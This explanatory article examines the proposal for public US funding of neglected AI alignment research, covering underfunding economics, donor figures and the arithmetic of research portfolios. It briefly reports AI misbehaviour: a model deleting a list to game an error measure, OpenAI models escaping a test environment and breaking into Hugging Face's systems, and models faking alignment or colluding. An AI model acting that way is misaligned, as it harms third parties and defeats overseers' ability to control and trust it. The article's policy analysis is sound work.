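# Public funding for neglected approaches to AI alignment

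## The proposal and where it came from

Public funding for neglected approaches to AI alignment is a proposal, made mainly to the US government, to spend public money on many different lines of research into keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. Its supporters want much of that money to go to research that companies and private donors neglect. The best-known statement of the idea is *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which AE Studio, an American software and AI research company, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2024. AE Studio wrote that few other things the federal government could do in the short term would be as valuable as this funding.

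### Alignment and research agendas

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. This is difficult because developers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training rewards results that score well on some measure, and a model can learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted.

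Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), give a small example in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). A model tasked with preventing sorting errors in a list deleted the list, since an empty list contains no errors. They see the same fault in a far more serious incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no person had directed them to. According to a March 2026 CNAS report, misalignment can arise from ordinary training, without an attacker, and may get worse as systems become more capable. If so, developers cannot count on more capable models to fix the problem.

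Nobody yet has a method that guarantees alignment in systems much more capable than people, so researchers follow different research agendas, each with its own methods and its own theory of what would make AI systems aligned. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to explain what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does, in the hope of catching bad aims before the model acts on them. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes Cognitive Emulation, a design investigated by the startup Conjecture that is meant to limit what a system can do and make it reason in ways that people can follow. Interpretability researchers mostly study existing models, whereas Conjecture would build a different kind of system from the start. A funder who backs only one of these agendas is relying on its theory being right.

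A neglected approach is an agenda that gets few researchers or little money relative to its possible value. Many ideas get no money because informed people think they are bad, and counting researchers does not distinguish them from good ideas that were unlucky.

### The November 2024 post

AE Studio published its proposal just after Donald Trump won the presidential election, when the Republican party was about to take broad control of the government. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on the risks of advanced AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. A day later he announced Stargate, a private AI venture with a pledged investment of $500 billion. AE Studio's staff had spent the months before the election talking to Republican lawmakers and their aides. They also knew that few conservatives worked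 on alignment. In their own survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), fewer than 2 per cent described themselves as conservative.

Most of the post is therefore advice on how to talk to Republicans about AI risk. The funding proposal takes up only a few sentences, which contain four claims. The authors support some of these claims much better than others.

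They do argue that the government should care about alignment. They write that an AI system outside American control would threaten US sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would, and that the country that solves alignment first could gain a lasting lead. They also hope that the alignment tax (the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system aligned) will be negative, because aligned systems are more useful. None of this shows that taxpayers, rather than OpenAI or Google, should pay for the research. The hope about the alignment tax even weakens the case for public funding, since a company that expects alignment research to improve its product has its own reason to fund it. A year later, AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, and a research director there, Cameron Berg, made the case for public funding in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National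 Security?* (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025). They argue that private labs work towards commercial performance and leave unsolved some problems that matter for national security but not for sales. They point out that the government has long paid for research on cryptography and semiconductor security for that reason.

The post gives one reason, in passing, for funding a wide range of neglected agendas, which is that the more organisations pursue unconventional directions, the better the chance that one of them solves alignment. Rosenblatt (2025) develops the argument in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, writing that jumping genes, continental drift and artificial neural networks all began as overlooked or fringe research. Rosenblatt expects most outlying ideas about alignment to fail, but argues that the few that work could greatly reduce an AI system's capacity to deceive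 or cause harm. If very capable AI is close, there is no time to try the ideas one after another, so Rosenblatt argues that funders should back them in parallel.

The historical examples are weak evidence because they are all successes. Without a count of the fringe ideas that failed, nobody can work out how often such ideas succeed. The argument from lack of time is better because it requires only that nobody can say in advance which agenda will work, not that fringe ideas are especially good.

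The third claim is the boldest and has the least support. AE Studio writes that government investment in a wide range of agendas "could be among the highest-EV actions" open to the federal government in the short term. EV, or expected value, is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The post hedges the claim twice ("we think", "could be") and gives no estimate to support it. To defend it, someone would have to say how much money the government should spend, how far that money would raise the chance of solving alignment, and how the result compares with other uses of the same effort. The size of the danger cannot settle that comparison, because if a catastrophe would be bad enough, almost any research that makes it slightly less likely looks worthwhile, and so does every other measure against it, including stricter rules for AI companies.

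The last part of the proposal is governance, which the authors want to be "lightweight". Their two models are the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Their partial argument is that restrictive rules would entrench bureaucracy and make serious technical work harder, and that a Republican government would not tolerate alignment measures that made American AI noticeably less capable. The second point is a political forecast, and even if it is right, it leaves open whether light rules would be safe enough. The authors also do not specify which rules would count as lightweight or which features of the two models a new programme should copy, and they mention Bell Labs only once, without describing it.

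One reader disputed the underlying reasoning in a long reply on the forum. The reader granted that some alignment research clearly improves today's products, but argued that this does not mean the research needed to control far more capable systems will do the same. The reader also thought it highly likely that AI development would have to slow down under serious regulation.

AE Studio has a direct interest in the proposal, which the authors disclose in a footnote. They write that they had been reluctant to lobby for neglected approaches because their company does exactly this research, but went ahead after others advised them to be more direct. A public programme of the kind they describe could well pay AE Studio. That does not make the argument wrong, and readers can check most of it without trusting the company. The interest matters more for claims that only the authors can vouch for,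 such as that lawmakers were receptive to a public-private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or that their own early research results are encouraging.

### Earlier and later versions

The comparison with the Manhattan Project was already eighteen months old. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made it in Politico's *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, and a week later worked out the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond gave the project five functions:

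- bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols;
- speed up the construction of government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks;
- compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities;
- let academics and other outside scientists study the insides of large models;
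- run a computing platform on which the government could train models for its own use.

Hammond also proposed three safety tiers, based on the ratings for biological laboratories. Companies could keep using and extending existing models freely. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, they would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the trained model's parameters private. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres.

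This is much less light-touch than AE Studio's version, although Hammond also opposed broad licensing of AI. Hammond wanted the leading alignment organisations to have a large say in the research priorities, or even to run the project, while AE Studio wants money for work outside the mainstream. Hammond also wanted the government to build models more powerful than any that companies could afford, including dangerous ones, to learn early what they can do. GPT-4 had cost $200 million or less to train, and the original Manhattan Project had cost $24 billion in present-day dollars, so Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough. Scanlon and Egan put the projected spending of leading US companies on AI infrastructure in 2026 at more than $700 billion, so a few billion would no longer put a government ahead of them, though it could still pay for a great deal of research.

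Others quickly took up the slogan. Days after Hammond's essay, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would gather leading minds to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. The other half of the proposal, the emphasis on neglected work, came from AE Studio itself. The company dates its research of this kind to early 2023, and its December 2023 post on its "neglected approaches" put forward ten ideas from outside the field's mainstream.

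By the autumn of 2024, some people wanted "a Manhattan Project for AI" to advance the technology, while others wanted one to keep it within limits of safety and prudence (Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*). On 19 November 2024, all twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). They defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The program was their first recommendation and included long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and a top defence priority rating for supplies. The recommendation does not mention alignment. AE Studio's post was not a response to it, since Larks (2024) had linked to the post on another forum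 two days earlier.

Rosenblatt did respond, around the time of Trump's return to office, with an op-ed in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, *How Trump can make AI safe*. Rosenblatt agreed with the commissioners on the urgency and the need for a Manhattan Project, and asked for one that would put far more money into "neglected, moonshot approaches" to alignment and pursue several of them at once. But Rosenblatt ended the op-ed by asking for a project that prioritizes both capabilities and alignment. A reader of the November post had already warned that Congress might create the project out of concern for safety, but that it could then drift towards building more powerful AI because of the person appointed to lead it.

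The proposal has since become more specific and somewhat more demanding. In February 2025 Rosenblatt suggested grants, computing credits and preferential contracts for companies that adopt good alignment methods, with no penalty for the rest. By December 2025 Rosenblatt and Berg wanted major Defense Department contracts to require companies to devote computing resources to alignment research, though this would bind only firms that sell to the military.

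When AE Studio wrote the original post, it hoped that Trump and close allies such as Elon Musk would take AI risk seriously, but that hope has fared less well. By February 2025 Vice President JD Vance was urging governments to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of "AI safety". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration has attacked the effective altruism movement for promoting AI "doom". Which party hears the case for funding affects the chances of adoption but not the strength of the case.

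### The questions that decide it

Whether the proposal is sound turns on these questions:

- Do companies and donors really leave valuable alignment research unfunded, and if aligned systems are better products, why would they?
- Does spreading money over many agendas raise the chance that at least one succeeds, or does it mostly take money and people away from the best ones?
- Are there enough promising neglected agendas, and enough people able to pursue them, to absorb a large public budget?
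- What made the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs succeed, and does alignment research resemble the work done there?
- Can a public agency pick unconventional projects well and pay for them quickly, without drifting towards safe choices or towards building more capable AI?
- How much would the money change the outcome, compared with other things a government could do about the same risk?
- Would research and light rules be enough if AI capabilities advance faster than the research does, or would governments need binding limits as well?

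## Why companies and donors leave some research unfunded

Several of the world's richest companies already employ alignment researchers, so AE Studio's proposal needs a reason why taxpayers should pay for more. The economist Richard Nelson offered a general one in 1959, when he argued that firms spend too little on basic research, which seeks understanding rather than a particular product. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave the argument its standard form.

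### Why firms spend too little on research

A firm pays for a project if it expects to earn more than it spends, while society gains if the total benefit to everyone exceeds the cost. These two conditions nearly always coincide for a loaf of bread, but they often don't for knowledge, because any number of people can use an idea at once and its discoverer can rarely charge them all. Economists call a good with these properties a public good.

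Suppose a method would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $200 million, but none will spend $100 million to get $40 million, and each can hope that another goes first. One company could in principle develop the method and sell it to the other four, but such sales are difficult. Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth until the seller explains it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. A patent protects the seller, but it also keeps the idea from people who could have used it at no extra cost.

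Basic research is also slow and risky. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), a firm may hesitate to stake most of its money on a project that will probably fail, even if success would be very valuable. A government can spread that risk over all its taxpayers and give the results away. Arrow concluded that research funding should come from the government or another body that does not have to make a profit. Charities also fit that description.

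Companies also have too little incentive to fund safety research, for the same reason that a factory spends too little on preventing pollution when it does not pay for the damage downstream. The law can make a company pay compensation, but never more than the company owns, so the company would not pay for most of the damage from the worst disasters.

*Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies study of government support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public funding but concludes from the evidence that markets alone would invest too little in scientific and technological knowledge.

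### How well the argument fits alignment

Companies do pay for some alignment research, and the best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Rosenblatt notes that researchers developed RLHF as an alignment technique, and that the leading companies now use it because they could not compete without it. The research was worth paying for even though OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 and their rivals copied it.

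AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises the economist Nathan Rosenberg's 1990 attempt to answer that question. His reasons included the advantage of being first and the need for expertise to use other people's discoveries. Both apply to AI companies. A company that fears a catastrophe has another reason not to mind rivals copying its alignment methods, since it is safer if they use them.

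Each AI company has a financial reason to let its rivals pay for alignment research that would benefit them all. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' joint industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million in October 2023. That is a tiny sum for companies of this size, as the public-good argument predicts. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform for charitable grants, the fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have also put money into a research fund at Britain's AI Security Institute, but nobody has published how much each gave.

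Stronger property rights would not solve this underfunding. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, describe direct subsidies and stronger property rights as two basic tools for a government that thinks the market supplies too little research. A drug patent delays cheap copies, but a patent on a method that stops AI systems from deceiving people would discourage other developers from using it, when the aim is for them to adopt it.

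Risk explains why companies leave some of this research unfunded better than delay does. A company may reasonably refuse to fund an agenda that has a 2 per cent chance of working, even if it would wait ten years for a safer return. Delay is a weaker explanation because the price of a company reflects its prospects, so even an owner about to retire and sell has reason to fund research that pays off later, as the forum post *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* explains. AI investors are already paying for data centres in the hope of profits years away. And if very capable AI will arrive within a few years, as many people who want this research believe, the benefits would come soon.

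The argument fits best when the harm falls on outsiders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, they harmed another company. OpenAI bore part of the harm too, because customers and officials noticed, but a company has little commercial reason to prevent the part that falls on others. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) points out that, to meet a regulator's standards, a developer may even want to understate what its model can do. The paper describes this as a structural reason why companies might spend too little on detecting hidden capabilities, though it adds that Anthropic has done some work of this kind.

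In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue more broadly that market competition alone will not produce an understanding of how AI models work. They cite past criticism of OpenAI for giving alignment work very little computing power, and the tendency of AI companies to move resources towards their most profitable uses. They admit that they do not know what share OpenAI gives to such research today, so their conclusion that it is probably small is a plausible guess.

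### The negative alignment tax

AE Studio argues to reluctant companies that alignment need not cost them anything. In early 2025 it compared alignment to clean energy, which people dismissed for decades as an expensive luxury. The price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 today, and in many regions it is now cheaper than fossil fuels. AE Studio attributes the fall to research, supportive policy and large-scale production. It expects aligned AI to follow the same path, from a costly constraint to the option that buyers prefer. Rosenblatt made the same case with the F-16, a light fighter that military leaders first dismissed as impractical but that went on to outperform heavier aircraft.

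The evidence is a list of ten research papers whose methods, in Rosenblatt's view, improve both alignment and performance. In one, a small add-on model called Aligner corrects a larger model's answers and makes them more helpful, harmless and honest. In another, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones. After an hour of training on about 50,000 examples, these models matched the mathematical reasoning of models trained on far more data.

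The Aligner result supports the claim, but several of the others show only that a model became better at mathematics or planning, which is not the same as reliably pursuing what its users intend. One paper on the list points the other way, because it describes a case in which RLHF damaged some of a model's abilities. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF made this alignment tax smaller. AE Studio itself concedes that methods like these are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models have more ways to get around human oversight.

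A bigger difficulty is that the argument weakens the case for public money. If the $100 million method would improve one company's product enough to earn it $150 million, that company will pay for the method without help, and a subsidy would only replace the company's money with public money. Public funding adds research only when a project's benefit to society exceeds its cost but its benefit to any single company does not. The more often alignment pays for itself, the fewer such projects there are. One of Rosenblatt's policy ideas has this problem. It would require data centres on federal land to reserve some of their computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research, which companies already have the most reason to fund.

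Supporters can reply that alignment will be profitable eventually but is not yet. In many industries the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If the first unit costs *C*, the *n*th unit costs *C* × *n*^(−*b*), where *b* measures how fast producers learn. If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, it takes about 26 doublings to get from $100 to $0.30. Whoever pays for the early doublings bears high prices that everybody who comes later avoids. The public-good problem therefore applies to experience as well as ideas, which is a reasonable argument for a temporary subsidy.

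It is less clear that alignment has a learning curve like that of solar panels. Solar manufacturers made much the same product for fifty years, and their customers could measure its output in watts. Alignment researchers get a new generation of models every few months, and their old methods may no longer work on it. They also have no agreed measure of success. RLHF went from experiment to standard practice, but companies paid for a good deal of the early work themselves. This shows that alignment research can be profitable, which also makes RLHF a poor precedent for a subsidy.

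The two parts of AE Studio's case therefore apply to different research. Companies can usually be relied on to fund work with a negative alignment tax. The case for public money applies to work that is expensive or unlikely to succeed, that helps every developer equally, or that protects people who are not customers.

### How much money donors provide

Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an estimate that the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar allocated to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that gives researchers computing power and data. This ratio is weak evidence of how neglected alignment in particular is, because most of the private money goes to building and running AI systems, and NAIRR supports many kinds of research.

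The charitable money is easier to count. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

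Manifund lists thirteen funders, whose figures add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others, and include work on policy and other risks as well as alignment. Even so, charitable funding has roughly tripled in a year, and more than half of it comes from one organisation.

That concentration may matter more than the total. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) repeats a LessWrong analysis of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for technical AI safety in 2024. The grants totalled $28 million, and 68 per cent went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do and how they behave. If the percentage refers to money, all other technical research got about $9 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy widened its range by inviting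 proposals in 21 research areas, on which it planned to spend $40 million.

Donors don't seek profit, so they turn down good research for different reasons than companies do. Coefficient Giving writes that staff time is its main constraint, and that it expects to keep refusing even good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets. Its grants mostly start from its own research, not from applications. Longview Philanthropy and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic, two other large funders, also find most of their grantees themselves, so an unknown researcher with an unusual idea has to be noticed before being funded.

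Results from smaller funds that take applications suggest that some decent projects go unfunded. In a 2026 round on the site grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the organisers had only $1 million and funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. A fund for research on corrigibility (designing AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off) paid $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Some of the rejected projects were surely weak, and others may have found money elsewhere. The sums are also small enough that a slightly more generous donor could cover them without government help.

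### Crowded and thin agendas

The 2025 Shallow Review, an annual catalogue of technical AI safety research by the research firm Arb, has the most detailed count of people working on different research agendas. The table shows some of the largest and smallest agendas for which Arb estimated the number of full-time staff.

| Agenda | What its researchers try to do | Full-time staff | Papers and posts in the year |
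|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out, part by part, the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 | 33 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find out how they fail | 100+ | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what a model is able to do | 100+ | 34 |
| Safeguards | Detect and block harmful behaviour while a model is running | 100+ | 6 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can interpret | 50–100 | 44 |
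| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works if it has enough data and training | 5–10 | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict when a model will behave in extreme ways, from a formal account of how it works | 1–10 | 5 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Find the brain circuits behind human moral instincts and adapt them for AI | 1–5 | 6 |
| Human inductive biases | Connect the way AI systems learn with the way people learn | 4 | 6 |
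| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned | 3 | 6 |

These numbers are rough because Arb's team spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Someone involved in AE Studio's line of work pointed out in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* that the entry on that work contained invented titles and a nonexistent critique. That entry also lists 15 people for AE Studio's "neglected approaches" programme, more than for any of the five thin agendas in the table.

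Dividing a field finely can make any agenda in it look neglected, but theory has few people even when its agendas are counted together. Arb lists nine agendas under theory and gives staff estimates for eight. Those eight total between 14 and 73 people, while reverse engineering alone has at least 100.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution's founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Some will come from research agendas with few staff that Arb had already counted, but this one private grant could still add as many people to this kind of research as a sizeable government programme would.

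### Have the labs made too few bets?

Resolution's founders think the problem is worst inside the AI companies. They believe that most safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that even researchers who join a company to try something different get drawn into urgent work on current models. The founders have an interest in saying so, because they are raising money and hiring for an alternative.

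Taken literally, the claim does not fit the Shallow Review well. The Shallow Review lists Google or Google DeepMind as a funder of at least fifteen agendas, including debate (having AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the truth), mild optimisation (building systems that aim for good enough instead of the maximum) and the study of how multiple AI systems behave together. Anthropic funds work on removing dangerous material from training data, detecting lies and shaping a model's character, among other things.

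Most of the companies' agendas, however, involve testing, monitoring or adjusting models of the present kind. The funders of theory that Arb names are charities and British public bodies, not frontier labs. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also both support what researchers call pragmatic interpretability, which uses lighter tools on immediate safety problems and gives up the goal of understanding a model completely. That may well be sensible, but it is also the drift towards near-term work that Resolution's founders describe. A narrower version of their claim holds up, which is that the companies try many methods but few that would still make sense if today's kind of AI turned out to be impossible to align by trial and error.

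### What experts would fund

A research agenda with little funding may simply be a bad one, so it helps to know what researchers think deserves money. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did. Respondents scored each area they knew from 1 to 5 for importance (would solving it greatly reduce the risk of severe harm?) and for tractability (would an extra $10 million over two years bring measurable progress?). O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying each one's average importance score by its average tractability score.

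Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 out of 25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second, tests for deception and scheming third, and monitoring of AI agents fourth. Six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Traditional machine-learning theory, such as the study of why very large networks learn as well as they do, ranked near the bottom.

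The experts mostly favour the kinds of work that already have the most people, and O'Brien and colleagues think even these have too little money for their importance. An agenda can therefore have more researchers than others and still be short of funds, which complicates the case for funding whatever is least popular.

The survey is weak evidence against agendas that few people work on, however. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. O'Brien and colleagues also left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few respondents rated them, and an agenda with five researchers in the world is especially likely to be excluded for that reason. Their definition of tractability favours work that shows results within two years for $10 million, as they acknowledge. Several areas scored high on importance but lower on tractability. Eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal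 what it knows even when its answers are misleading, scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Protecting AI systems through access controls scored 4.75 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for problems like these, and a government is better placed than most donors to run them.

Other lists are less useful for choosing what to fund. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by an international group of AI scientists, describes many areas that need work but does not rank them, as O'Brien and colleagues note.

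### What new philanthropic money changes

A public programme of $200 million a year would have been larger than everything Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed considerably more than that. It is also preparing for a large increase in money from new donors, though it says nobody knows how much will come or when.

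The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, is one likely source of funding. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in this area in 2026. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of models. By November it had not published a list of these grants, and it does not take applications for AI safety work. Anthropic's shareholders are another source. The company's founders have pledged to give away much of their wealth, and a stock market flotation would let them start, but the pledges are not legally binding.

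All this weakens the simplest argument for public funding, that nobody else will pay. By Arrow's reasoning, the money should come from a body that does not need a profit, and several such bodies now have very large budgets. A government that copied their grants would mostly be paying for work that billionaires would otherwise fund.

The remaining argument is about who chooses which research to fund. If one donor supplies half the money, its mistakes affect the whole field, so a second large funder with different staff and opinions would be useful even if its judgment were no better. The new donors would also owe their fortunes to the companies whose methods the research might discredit. Some funders already guard against this kind of conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving donates its shares in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, and the Astralis Foundation,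 which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A public agency could be similarly independent of the companies, but it would answer to politicians, who may also want AI companies to prosper.

Extra funding achieves less when there are too few researchers to use it. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution's founders add that experienced researchers who could lead new teams are especially scarce. Government grants to the same few hundred specialists would mainly raise their pay. A government could do more by bringing in people donors do not reach, for instance through university posts, training and access to computing power. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that NAIRR's two-year pilot supported more than 600 research and teaching projects, many of which might not otherwise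 have happened, but met only a fraction of the demand.

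## Why fund many agendas and not one

AE Studio's case for a wide range of agendas relies on the fact that several long shots can add up to a good chance of success. The size of that chance depends heavily on whether the agendas would fail for the same reasons.

### The chance that at least one works

Suppose a funder backs *n* agendas, and agenda *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a method that keeps very capable AI systems aligned. If the agendas are independent, meaning that the failure of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

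*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If ten agendas each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. This is the reasoning behind hits-based funding, in which a funder accepts that most projects will fail because a rare success would make up for the failures. *Making a conservative case for alignment* uses the term for the research it recommends the government support. On its website, AE Studio describes its work as taking many shots on goal, each with perhaps a small chance of being the one that matters.

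Each extra agenda adds less than the one before to the chance that at least one succeeds. The first adds 5 percentage points and the tenth about 3, and a funder would need 59 to reach 95 per cent. The 5 per cent chance assumed for each agenda is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the chance that any alignment agenda will succeed. Funding ten agendas helps much less if each is less likely to succeed. The chance of at least one success is less than 10 per cent if each has a 1 per cent chance, and about 1 per cent if each has one chance in a thousand.

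### What shared assumptions do

Real agendas are rarely independent. Several may assume, for example, that people can check an AI system's work more easily than they can do it themselves. If that is false, they all fail. The table shows how a shared assumption affects ten agendas when each still has a 5 per cent chance of success overall.

| How often all ten fail together | Each agenda's chance the rest of the time | Chance that at least one succeeds |
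|---|---|---|
| Never (independent agendas) | 5% | 40% |
| Half the time | 10% | 33% |
| Three times in four | 20% | 22% |
| Nine times in ten | 50% | 10% |
| Nineteen times in twenty | 100% | 5% |

If the ten agendas share an assumption that is false half the time, each must succeed 10 per cent of the time when the assumption is true to average 5 per cent overall. At least one of them then succeeds in 65 per cent of the cases where the assumption is true, or 33 per cent of all cases.

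If there is a nine-in-ten chance that the agendas' shared assumption is false, adding ten more that rely on it would leave the total chance of success at 10 per cent, because none of them can help in that case. Adding a single agenda that does not need the assumption would raise the total to more than 14 per cent, even if that agenda has only a 5 per cent chance of success. Two fully independent agendas with that same chance would do almost as well as the original ten. A funder should therefore care more about how many different assumptions its projects rely on than about how many projects it supports.

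Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to work out how much real alignment methods overlap. They looked at using several methods on the same system so that each can catch what the others miss, but the arithmetic is similar for funding several agendas. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always failed together.

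Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could cause each of seven alignment methods to fail. The conditions include a model that pretends to be aligned during training, a sudden jump in AI capabilities, collusion between AI systems, and developers' unwillingness to accept a high alignment tax. The same five conditions threaten the three methods that are cheapest to adopt: RLHF, a version of it in which an AI system supplies the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. This is mainly because all three adjust a model that developers have already trained in the usual way.

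The methods with fewer weaknesses were the expensive ones, such as Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue its own goals. Dung and Mai think frontier labs are unlikely to pay for it, because they would risk falling behind rivals, and suggest that publicly financed programmes might. This is a better reason for public money than neglect alone, because it helps distinguish the neglected work that would add to what companies already do. This reason does not apply to every useful combination of methods. Debate and representation engineering (finding and altering the concepts inside a model) had only one clear weakness in common, but Dung and Mai think frontier labs are well placed to study how to combine them.

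These ratings are the judgments of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. Some of the ratings are also unsettled. In their table, the researchers rate iterated amplification, in which a person splits tasks into pieces for AI helpers, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Counting shared weaknesses also does not show how likely each one is to matter.

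Agendas can also be related in a way that helps the funder. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that some problems in basic research have only one right approach, which nobody knows beforehand. If only one agenda can be right, the failure of one makes the others more likely to succeed. Ten such agendas with a 5 per cent chance each would together have a 50 per cent chance of success, the highest possible for ten agendas with those odds.

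### Why parallel research can be worth its cost

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) examines when the US Air Force should develop several rival designs at once. It concludes that doing so makes most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. It also helps if early work can remove much of the uncertainty.

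Nelson (1961) illustrated the point with a fighter aircraft, an example that *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) retells and extends. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which would need another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which would need $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a poor design only if it has no good one.

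| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Build one prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Build two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Build three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Build up to three, one after another, until one is good | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, since the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. A third saves more time but costs a little more, and Nelson found it worth building if each month of delay costs $1 million. Nelson did not consider building prototypes one after another, which Scherer found to be the cheapest and slowest option.

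The case for funding alignment agendas in parallel therefore depends on time being short, as Rosenblatt believes it is. If there were decades to spare, a government could save money by trying a few agendas, learning from them, and then trying others. The comparison with aircraft is too optimistic in one respect, because even Nelson's poor design eventually flies, whereas an alignment agenda may never produce anything that works.

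Dasgupta and Maskin explain why researchers left to themselves would choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two competing teams choose projects, and society benefits only from the better result. The winning team takes the whole reward, as with a patent or the credit for a discovery. Unusual projects cost more, but they are less likely to fail at the same time as the rival team's project.

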